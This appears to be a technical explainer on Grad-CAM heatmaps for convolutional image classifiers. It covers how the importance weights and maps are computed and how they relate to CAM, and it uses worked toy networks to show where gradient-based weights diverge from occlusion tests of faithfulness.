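# Grad-CAM: what its importance weights claim and how occlusion tests its faithfulness

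## Convolutional networks, heatmaps and faithfulness

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. For a given image and a class such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap, which is a coarse grid of values enlarged to the size of the image. High values mark the regions that supposedly mattered most for that class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method as a way to explain convolutional neural networks without changing or retraining them. Many variants followed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such maps and still treats gradient-based methods as the reference point for most of the research. The heatmaps are quick to compute and look persuasive, which is a good reason to ask how well they describe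 what the network computed.

### From an image to class scores

A colour image enters a network as a block of numbers, with three colour values for every pixel. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small block of trained weights, across this input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The results form a two-dimensional grid called a feature map, or channel. Each position in the grid is a cell, and the number there is the cell's activation. Each filter in a layer produces its own feature map, and the next layer takes the whole stack as its input.

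The Stanford CS231n course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* describe a small classifier that sorts 32 × 32 pixel images into ten categories. Twelve filters turn the image into twelve feature maps of 32 × 32 cells. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, and a pooling layer shrinks each map to 16 × 16 cells. Finally, a fully connected layer computes ten class scores, each a weighted sum of all 3,072 remaining activations. Practical networks stack many more layers in much the same order.

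High values in a feature map typically mark where the feature its filter has learned is present (*Human-aligned Deep Learning*, 2025). In early layers that feature may be an edge or a blotch of colour, and in later layers a wheel-like pattern or part of an object. The Stanford notes use "neuron" for one cell, but Selvaraju and colleagues use it for a whole channel, so their "neuron importance weights" are weights on entire feature maps.

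A last function, softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a class can therefore rise because its own score went up or because the scores of other classes went down. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman generated artificial images that maximise a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they optimised the score before softmax so that the procedure would concentrate on that class. Grad-CAM also starts from this score.

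### Gradients and receptive fields

The gradient of a class score gives, for each number that feeds into the score, the rate at which the score changes when that number increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all of these rates in a single backward pass, for the pixels or for the cells of any feature map between the pixels and the score.

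Simonyan and colleagues motivate the use of gradients with a linear model. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$y^c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial I}\Big|_{I_0}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ holds the slopes at $I_0$. A small change to a pixel with a large slope changes the score a lot.

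That is a statement about small changes, but people usually want to know what would happen if part of the image were removed. The two effects can be very different. Suppose a score depends on the amount $x$ of some feature as $\min(1, x)$, which a ReLU layer can easily produce. At $x = 3$ the slope is zero, because slightly more or less of the feature makes no difference, but removing the feature entirely drops the score from 1 to 0. Eshghi and colleagues point out that gradients measure local sensitivity, which need not be causal contribution, and they list this kind of saturation among the persistent weaknesses of gradient-based heatmaps.

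The other piece of background concerns where in the image a cell gets its information. The receptive field of a cell is the part of the input image that can affect it. It grows with every layer, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a simple chain of layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions by which the filter of layer $i$ moves at each step. VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014 and the main test case for Grad-CAM, shows how fast this adds up. It has thirteen convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, in five blocks, and a pooling layer of width and stride 2 after each block. Up to the last convolutional layer, the convolutions add 4, 8, 24, 48 and 96 pixels, block by block, and the four poolings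 in between add 15. With the initial 1, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide. The fifth pooling brings it to 212, the figure that Araujo and colleagues list for the network. The input image is only 224 pixels wide.

A heatmap from that last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells. Enlarged to the image, each cell covers a square of about 16 × 16 pixels, but its activation can depend on pixels almost anywhere in the image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a pixel's influence falls off in a roughly Gaussian curve from the centre of the receptive field, and that the pixels with real effect fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. A cell's position is therefore a fair but not certain guide to where its information comes from. In deeper networks the theoretical field extends even further beyond the cell's square, and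 in ResNet-50 it is 483 pixels wide.

### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM's predecessor avoids gradients altogether. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that one type of network practically contains its own heatmap. In such a network the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean, and one linear layer turns these means into class scores. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ for the trained weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The score is then

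$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The second form only changes the order of the sums, but it is the whole method. The bracket holds one number per cell, and the average of these numbers is the score. Those numbers, enlarged to the size of the image, are the class activation map, or CAM. (Zhou and colleagues leave out the factor $1/Z$, which only rescales the map, and set the bias of the final layer to zero.)

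For example, suppose there are two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds to ears and has activation 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The second responds to grass and has activation 2 in both bottom cells and 0 elsewhere. Each has a mean of 1. If the weights for "dog" are 3 for ears and −1 for grass, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The map has 12 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −2 in each bottom cell. These four values average 2, so the map accounts for the whole score.

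Class activation mapping (CAM) restricts the architecture because it needs a single weight $w^c_k$ from each channel $k$ to each class $c$. VGG-16 has no such weight because it ends in three fully connected layers. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016) lists their sizes: 25,088 inputs lead to 4,096 units, then another 4,096, then 1,000 class scores, with a ReLU after each layer except the last. The 25,088 inputs are 512 channels of 7 × 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells in a channel has its own 4,096 weights into the next layer, and the results pass through two ReLUs before reaching a class score.

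To get a CAM anyway, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after the network's last convolutional layer with a new 1,024-channel convolutional layer, global average pooling and a softmax layer, then fine-tuned the result on 1.3 million images. The top prediction was wrong for 33.4% of validation images, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, an older network, this error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and fell to 44.9% only after they added two more convolutional layers.

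Modifying VGG for CAM reduces its accuracy only modestly. The bigger problem for someone who wants to understand a decision made by their deployed VGG-16 is that the heatmap explains the modified network instead. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged by replacing CAM's trained weight for each channel with the average gradient of the class score over that channel. Unlike CAM, it doesn't guarantee that the heatmap's cells add up to the score.

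### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates two standards for judging explanations such as heatmaps, which researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Both papers come from research on language, but the definitions also apply to images. Selvaraju and colleagues had already used "faithfulness" in nearly the same sense, for a visualisation's ability "to accurately explain the function learned by the model".

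Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on further search results but was only 82% accurate on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, while keeping its size the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

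A viewer who expects the network to use a stethoscope or a uniform would find a heatmap on someone's hair an implausible explanation for the answer "nurse", but it was apparently faithful. Most people would accept a heatmap centred on the stethoscope for the same network and photograph, but it would be wrong about the network and would have hidden the fault that the first one exposed. The evidence for the first heatmap is indirect. The misclassified female doctors and the effect of the new training data support the conclusion that this network relied on gender, but they do not confirm any particular heatmap cell by cell.

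Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or human-made labels, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Under this rule, some of the most impressive heatmap results are not evidence of faithfulness. For example, Zhou and colleagues used CAM to draw boxes around objects in the 2014 ImageNet challenge and got 37.1% error, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on such boxes. This shows that the maps tend to land on the object. But if a network relies on the background, a faithful heatmap should highlight the background, which would worsen its box score.

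Better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its decisions.

An explanation can be worth having without being perfectly faithful. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so there will always be inputs where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs, but there is still no settled way to do this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, and because these rest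 on different assumptions, their results can vary with the task and the model. Work on heatmaps also often uses a narrower notion of faithfulness. Eshghi and colleagues define it as whether the highlighted evidence is truly important to the output. A map could meet that definition by marking the right place without showing what the network did with the information there.

### Evidence and interpretation

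A heatmap is hard to call true or false. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by splitting every explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is objective information taken from the model, such as weights, gradients or activations. Interpretation is the meaning people attach to the evidence, in effect a hypothesis about its role in the model's computation. Evidence has no meaning by itself, so only an interpretation, such as the claim that a gradient shows how important a channel is, can be faithful or unfaithful.

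Attention, for example, is a mechanism that assigns a weight to each word of a network's input. The network uses these weights in its computation, and for years many researchers interpreted them as the importance of each word to the output. That interpretation was plausible, but later studies undermined it. In a linear regression, by contrast, the coefficients are themselves evidence of importance, because a larger coefficient means a larger contribution once the inputs are on a common scale.

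In CAM, each heatmap cell's contribution to the class score follows from algebra. Attributing that contribution to the pixels underneath the cell is a further hypothesis, because the cell's receptive field extends far beyond those pixels.

Rizzo and colleagues go through the same steps in order for Grad-CAM, starting with what the method extracts. It extracts the activations of a convolutional layer and computes an importance weight for each channel from gradients. This evidence covers only part of the network, because the gradient stops at the chosen layer and carries no information about how the earlier layers built the feature maps.

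Selvaraju and colleagues claim that each Grad-CAM weight captures the importance of a feature map for the class and, separately, that the finished heatmap highlights the important regions of the image. Rizzo and colleagues combine these claims when they write that the weights correspond to the parts of the input that influence the prediction most. The first claim is about channels and the second is about locations in the image, and either could be true without the other.

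Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by masking patches of the image, recording how much the class score changed, and correlating those changes with the heatmap. Rizzo and colleagues take a high correlation to mean high faithfulness. Masking patches is relevant to the claim about regions, but it doesn't switch off individual channels, so the claim about the weights needs other evidence.

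## Computing the importance weights and the heatmap

Grad-CAM needs a trained network, an image and a class. A forward pass computes the feature maps and the class score, and a backward pass then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the feature maps of one convolutional layer. As before, $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues define the importance weight $\alpha^c_k$ and the heatmap $L^c$ as

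$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The method averages the gradients of each channel, multiplies each feature map by its average gradient, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values for display. These steps take little computation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) reports that Grad-CAM took 30 minutes to compute heatmaps for 50,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, while ScoreCAM, which runs the network again for every channel, took more than 32 hours.

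The formulas leave several choices open, so two people may compute different Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same image and network.

### Choosing the score

Grad-CAM can compute a heatmap for any class, but the predicted class is the useful one for understanding a mistake. In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The heatmap for "hammerhead" covered the shark's tail rather than its whole body, which suggests that the tail caused the confusion. Grad-CAM also works with differentiable outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues computed heatmaps for answers to questions about an image and, using the log probability, for whole captions.

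Grad-CAM's definition uses the raw class score, before softmax. Some implementations use the probability instead, as Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out. This can easily happen by accident when a network's last layer is a softmax. To see what it changes, write $p^c$ for the probability of class $c$ and $M^c = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k$ for the raw-score map before ReLU. Cai derives the corresponding map for the probability from the derivative of softmax:

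$$M^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c \sum_{m \neq c} p^m \,(M^c - M^m)$$

The probability map compares the class with the other classes, weighting each of them by its probability. A region that supports two classes equally does not affect the comparison between them. For a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the raw-score map for "tiger cat" from Cai's ResNet-18 also highlighted the boxer, but the probability map did not.

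The disadvantage of using probabilities is that the whole map fades when the network is very confident, because the probabilities of all the other classes approach 0 as $p^c$ approaches 1. Cai's network identified an axolotl with a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1. The probability map did not highlight the animal, but the raw-score map did. Rescaling can brighten a faint map, but single precision rounds such a probability to exactly 1, which loses part of the gradient. Cai instead uses the sum of the raw score and the log probability, which adds the comparison with rival classes to the raw-score map.

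Lerma and Lucas raise a different objection to raw scores. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a channel that raises every score equally has no effect on them, but it can still get a large importance weight for every class. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't control this shared part of the scores. Two networks could in principle agree on every probability around an image and still have very different raw-score heatmaps, though Lerma and Lucas don't give an example of two trained networks where this happens. They prefer probabilities for gradient-based methods in general, but concede that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores because its probability gradients vanish near saturation.

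An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows how little a raw-score map can depend on the final decision. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.4 to about $10^{-20}$, but the heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. The researchers present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It could also be read as a weakness, in that the map for a class looks much the same whether the network favours that class or gives it almost no probability. To understand why the network chose one class over another, it helps to look at the maps for both.

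### Choosing the layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to the most abstract features while still recording where they are. Fully connected layers lose that spatial information. The researchers computed "tiger cat" heatmaps at different layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and localisation got progressively worse towards the earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps located the cat and the dog correctly within the last set of blocks, which all share one grid size, but failed further back, beyond the layers that shrink the grid.

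The Grad-CAM paper says heatmaps from earlier layers are worse because those layers have smaller receptive fields and respond to local features. Using a single weight per channel probably adds to the problem. An early channel that detects edges is active on the cat, the dog and the furniture, and one weight raises or lowers all three together. In a late layer, a channel may be active only on cat faces, so its feature map already separates the cat from everything else.

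Late layers have coarse grids. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that, for images of 224 × 224 pixels, the last layers typically have 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells and earlier ones 56 × 56. They find the maps from earlier layers finer but noisy and less specific to the class. Their method multiplies the map from an early layer by the maps from deeper ones, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. This sharpens the heatmap, but it can't restore a region that the original maps left out.

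The term "the last convolutional layer" is ambiguous because a normalisation step and a ReLU usually follow the convolution. Cai distinguishes the output of the convolution from the output of the layer that feeds into the pooling. Several variants of Grad-CAM produce different maps when applied to the convolution's output but identical maps when applied to the pooling's input. Selvaraju and colleagues use the feature maps after ReLU.

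In VGG-16, Grad-CAM can also use the feature maps from before or after the final max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block of cells. The backward pass sends the gradient only to the cell that supplied this maximum, so at least 147 of the 196 cells in each 14 × 14 channel have a gradient of exactly zero. The average gradient over all 196 cells is therefore a quarter of the average over the 49 pooled cells. This factor is the same for every channel, so both choices give the same relative importance weights, but the weights multiply a 14 × 14 grid of activations before pooling and a 7 × 7 grid after it.

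### Averaging, summing and ReLU

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the importance weight as a "partial linearization" of the part of the network that follows the chosen layer. The gradients replace that part with a linear function that has a separate slope for each cell of each channel. Averaging then replaces the slopes within each channel with their mean. This loses nothing if the slopes are equal, but positive and negative slopes can cancel, leaving a channel that matters a great deal to the score with a weight near zero.

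The weighted sum of the feature maps can be positive or negative in each cell. In the dog example from the previous section, the ear cell was positive and the two grass cells were negative. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because they are interested only in features with a positive influence on the class, and they say that negative pixels probably belong to other categories. The map before ReLU is more informative for someone who wants to know what counted against a class.

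Some variants of Grad-CAM apply the ReLU to each channel's contribution before summing the channels, so evidence against the class in one channel cannot offset evidence for it in another. Cai argues for a single ReLU after the sum, treating each cell's total as its share of the score under the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Cai also tested the variants on a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, using the network's least likely class, a flower called yellow lady's slipper. A good heatmap for that class should avoid the animals, and Cai criticises the variants with an earlier ReLU for treating the location of objects as an explanation of the score.

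Selvaraju and colleagues measured the effect of these design choices by using the heatmaps to locate objects in ImageNet images. They drew a box around the largest connected region where the map was above 15% of its maximum, and counted an answer as correct only if both the class and the box were right. The table gives the error for one prediction per image.

| Variant | Top-1 localisation error |
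|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| No ReLU after the sum | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Largest gradient in each channel instead of the average | 59.96% |
| Backward pass that lets through only positive gradients, at positive activations | 59.14% |
| Backward pass that lets through only positive gradients, at any activation | 83.95% |

The standard version's error in this table differs from the 56.51% that the researchers report for VGG-16 in their main comparison. Both versions of their paper say that the two results used different numbers of crops per image, but they disagree about which result used ten, so it is safest to compare figures only within the table. VGG-16 also misclassifies about 30% of the images, and changing the heatmap cannot correct those errors.

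Leaving out the ReLU increases localization error by about 15 percentage points, by far the largest effect of any change to the forward part of the method. Some of this increase may come from rescaling. A threshold at 15% of the maximum excludes negative cells even without a ReLU. But if the software first shifts the lowest value to zero, as plotting code often does, cells that were at zero become positive. In a map with values of 12, 0, −4 and −4, the cell at 0 would move to 4 out of 16, or 25% of the maximum, and fall inside the box. Comparisons of maps with and without ReLU should therefore keep zero fixed when rescaling.

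Using absolute gradients reduced the localization error slightly, even though an absolute value can't distinguish a channel that supports the class from one that opposes it. The researchers thought the resulting maps looked a bit worse, and noted that most ImageNet images contain only one class. On such images, a map that marks every object does well on the localization test. As with CAM's box scores, locating objects well isn't evidence that a map is faithful to the model.

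### Enlarging and normalising the heatmap

Most implementations enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid becomes about 32 pixels wide, twice the width of a cell in a 14 × 14 grid. The smooth contours between cells come from the interpolation and add no information about the network. Domeniconi and colleagues also warn that interpolation introduces artefacts and obscures fine detail. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network to outline objects, the network missed the thin frames of bicycles, possibly because the 14 × 14 grid was too coarse.

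Normalisation usually divides the map by its maximum, so the brightest cell always has the value 1. This makes the map easy to view but removes its absolute scale. A class with weak evidence gets a map as vivid as a class with strong evidence, so the brightness of two normalised maps can't be compared. The absolute scale matters in one version of the pointing game, which tests whether the highest point of a map falls on the right object. In this version, Selvaraju and colleagues also let each method reject a predicted class if the maximum of its map was below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for a competing method, c-MWP. Such a threshold is useless after normalisation because every maximum is 1. If all the cells are negative before ReLU, the map is zero everywhere and the division fails, so code should catch this case and return an empty map.

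To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combine the heatmap with guided backpropagation, which computes gradients back to the pixels but, at each ReLU, keeps only positive gradients at positive activations. Guided backpropagation produces sharp images of edges and textures that look nearly the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation image. The heatmap restricts the detail to one region, so a viewer can see the cat's stripes without the dog. In a study, 43 online workers correctly identified which of two object categories a visualization depicted in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

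The same researchers also propose a "counterfactual" map, which is supposed to highlight regions that would make the network change its prediction. They multiply the gradients by −1 before averaging and leave everything else the same. This flips the sign of every importance weight, so the new map contains exactly the values that ReLU removed from the original, with their signs reversed. In the dog example, it would mark the two grass cells. The researchers expect that removing whatever is in those regions would make the network more confident in the class, which one can test by masking the regions and running the network again.

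### When the weights match those of CAM

Grad-CAM generalises CAM, and the proof is short. Take a network of the kind that CAM requires, with global average pooling, trained weights $w^c_k$ and, this time, a bias $b^c$ added to the score. Increasing any one cell of channel $k$ by a small amount increases the mean by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w^c_k/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and averaging it changes nothing:

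$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} \quad \text{for all } i,j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The importance weights are CAM's weights divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every channel, the two maps have the same shape before ReLU, and normalisation removes the constant. Adding up the unrectified Grad-CAM map over all cells gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = y^c - b^c$$

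The map's values add up to the score minus the bias. CAM's map is $Z$ times larger, so its values add up to $Z$ times this amount. In the dog example, CAM's values of 12, 0, −2 and −2 become 3, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the score of 2. After ReLU they add up to 3, so anyone checking this property has to use the map before ReLU.

Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all have this architecture. CAM and Grad-CAM therefore have the same localisation errors for GoogLeNet in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, 60.09% with one guess and 49.34% with five.

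The proof applies only to the feature maps that go directly into the pooling. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) follows the standard method but takes the feature maps from the last convolution. In that network, normalisation and SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, come between the convolution and the pooling. The gradients can then vary from cell to cell, and the map need not add up to the score. This has limited consequences for the study, which uses its heatmaps only as an indirect plausibility check. Using the output of the SiLU layer instead would preserve the guarantee.

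### Two networks with the same heatmap

Outside this architecture, averaging can hide real differences between networks. Suppose that two networks have the same two feature maps for an image:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Network A has no pooling. Its single linear layer has a separate weight for each cell of each channel, and no bias:

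$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 2 × 4 = 8 from channel 1 and 1 × 3 = 3 from channel 2, so the class score is 11. The layer is linear, so the gradients equal the weights. Their averages are (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 for channel 1 and (−1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0 for channel 2.

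Network B replaces each channel with its mean, 1.75 for channel 1 and 1.5 for channel 2, and multiplies these means by 4 and 0. Its score is 4 × 1.75 = 7. The gradient is 4/4 = 1 in every cell of channel 1 and 0 in every cell of channel 2, so the average gradients are again 1 and 0.

Both networks therefore have the heatmap

$$1 \cdot A^1 + 0 \cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

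ReLU changes nothing, since no cell is negative. After normalisation, the top left cell is 1, the bottom left 0.5 and the bottom right 0.25. The two heatmaps are identical, although A's score depends only on the top row and B's on all four cells of channel 1. Draelos and Carin use a similar small example to show what averaging removes.

Comparing the sum of the map with each network's score distinguishes the two networks. The sum is 7 for both, which equals B's score but is 4 less than A's score of 11. Channel 2, which has an importance weight of zero, accounts for 3 of the 4 missing points. A user can run this check on any network that ends in one linear layer by summing the map before ReLU and comparing the total with the score minus the bias. A mismatch shows that the map leaves out part of the score, but a match is weaker evidence because errors in different channels can cancel.

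## What an importance weight says about a feature map

Channel 2 of network A has an importance weight of zero but supplies 3 of the 11 points in the class score. Whether the weight is wrong depends on how people interpret it. By definition, a weight is the rate at which the score rises as the channel's activations rise. A stronger interpretation, that a weight is the amount the channel's presence adds to the score, doesn't follow from the definition. Neither does the strongest, that the weights identify the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction.

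### The weight as a rate

Suppose someone adds the same small amount $t$ to every cell of channel $k$ and changes nothing else. The score then starts to change at the rate

$$\frac{d y^c}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = Z\,\alpha^c_k$$

In network A, $Z$ is 4 and channel 1 has a weight of 1, so adding 0.1 to all four of its cells should raise the score by 0.4. It does, because the two top cells have slopes of 2 and the two bottom cells have slopes of 0. Adding 0.1 to every cell of channel 2 leaves the score at 11 because the slopes of −1 and 1 cancel, so the channel's weight of zero is correct as the rate at which the score changes when all its cells increase equally.

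Raising every cell of a feature map equally is an odd change, though. If a channel responds to ears, this change amounts to adding a trace of ear everywhere, including the sky. A photograph with a more prominent ear would raise a few cells a lot, and the change in the score would depend on the slopes in those cells.

The size of an importance weight also depends on the scale of the channel's activations. If a channel passes through a ReLU, its filter weights and bias can be multiplied by ten and the weights connecting it to the next layer divided by ten without changing any class score for any image. The channel's gradient, however, falls to a tenth. In network A, this would reduce the importance weight of channel 1 from 1 to 0.1, although the channel would still supply 8 points. The heatmap doesn't change, because Grad-CAM multiplies the smaller importance weight by activations that are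 ten times larger.

### The weight as the effect of a channel's presence

Selvaraju and colleagues rely on the stronger reading in the 2019 version of their paper, where they use the weights to explain predictions in words. They write that a high positive weight indicates that the presence of a channel's concept raises the class score, and a strongly negative weight indicates that its absence raises the score. They name the concepts with a method by Bau and colleagues, which labels a channel "book" or "sky" if its activations overlap enough with image regions that carry that label. They then sort the channels of the last convolutional layer by weight and list the names of the top five and bottom five.

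For a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, the channels ranked highest for "book-store" included detectors for books and shelves, and those ranked lowest included detectors for sky, road, water and cars. The researchers also show two failures. The network labelled one scene "rope bridge" although it contained no rope, and the named concepts, water and bridge, fitted the wrong label. In an image labelled "elevator door", the explanation omitted doors because the channels that detect them fell below the overlap threshold for being named.

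Sensible names are evidence that such a list is plausible, but there are two reasons to doubt that it describes what the channels contributed to a particular score. First, a channel that detects sky probably has activations near zero in a photograph of a bookshop, so it contributes almost nothing, however negative its weight. The weight indicates only that adding some sky would lower the score. Second, in a network with the architecture that CAM requires, each weight at the last layer is a trained weight divided by $Z$, so the weights are the same for every image. The top five and bottom five channels for "book-store" would then be the same for every photograph, including those without books.

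Multiplying the weight by the sum of the channel's activations, $\alpha^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$, largely removes both problems. This product is the channel's total contribution to the heatmap before ReLU. It is zero for an inactive channel, and changing the channel's units doesn't affect it. It is therefore better than the weight for ranking which channels mattered for one image.

To test whether the product measures how much a channel adds to the score, one can set all the channel's cells to zero, rerun the rest of the network and record how far the score falls. In network B, removing channel 1 lowers the score by 7 points and removing channel 2 leaves it unchanged, which matches the products of 7 and 0. The products always match these drops in networks with CAM's architecture, provided one uses the raw score and the feature maps that feed the pooling. In network A, the products are again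 7 and 0, but removing channel 1 lowers the score by 8 points and removing channel 2 lowers it by 3.

### Weights have no position

Each Grad-CAM weight is a single number for a whole channel, so the weights can't correspond to the parts of the input that influence the prediction most, although Rizzo and colleagues report this as Grad-CAM's claim. Rearranging the cells of channel 1 in network B, so that the 4 moves from the top left to the bottom right, changes the heatmap but not the weights or the score. Likewise, a ResNet-50 has the same last-layer weights for "tiger cat" whether the cat is on the left, on the right or absent. Positions come entirely from the feature maps, so any claim about parts of the image has to be a claim about the heatmap.

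*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines a weaker version of the claim. If one channel has a higher weight than another, they argue, the region where it is active should matter at least as much as the other's. They enlarged individual feature maps to the size of the image, used each as a mask to keep only the region it highlighted, and ran the network on the result. In their example, three channels had weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the highest weight highlighted the animal's head, but keeping that region raised the score least. They suggest that vanishing gradients and the averaging of gradients may be responsible.

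This is a single illustration, and it tests regions rather than channels. The part of the image the mask leaves visible activates many channels besides the one that supplied the mask, so the score reflects their combined effect. Wang and colleagues' own method applies a softmax to these region scores across channels and uses the results as its weights. Softmax makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class.

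### Why gradients and removal disagree

In network A, the disagreement comes entirely from averaging, because the unaveraged gradients give the channels the same 8 and 3 points as removal does. Cai proves a similar result for cells. If the network is replaced with its first-order approximation, each cell's Shapley value is the sum of gradient times activation over all channels. Averaging the gradients loses this property, except at the layer before global average pooling. Cai nonetheless defends averaging because individual gradients can be noisy or vanish, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. How much averaging changes the result depends on how much the gradients vary from cell to cell, and *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes such variation as common.

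Saturation makes the gradient disagree with the effect of removal, and no way of averaging gradients can fix this. In the earlier example of $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 3$, the slope is zero although removal lowers the output by 1. If every cell of a channel is saturated like this, every gradient is zero and so is any average of them. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) addresses this by replacing the gradient with one accumulated along a path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual value. Between 0 and 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1, which matches the effect of removal. Approximating this average takes several backward passes instead of one.

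Cai's ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives to the first-order approximation. They don't help with this kind of saturation, because the second derivative of $\min(1, x)$ at 3 is zero, like the first. The raw score's second derivatives are also zero in any network of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, except at points where a ReLU or a pooling cell switches. In such a network, the second-order correction can only come from the log-probability part of the score that Cai uses.

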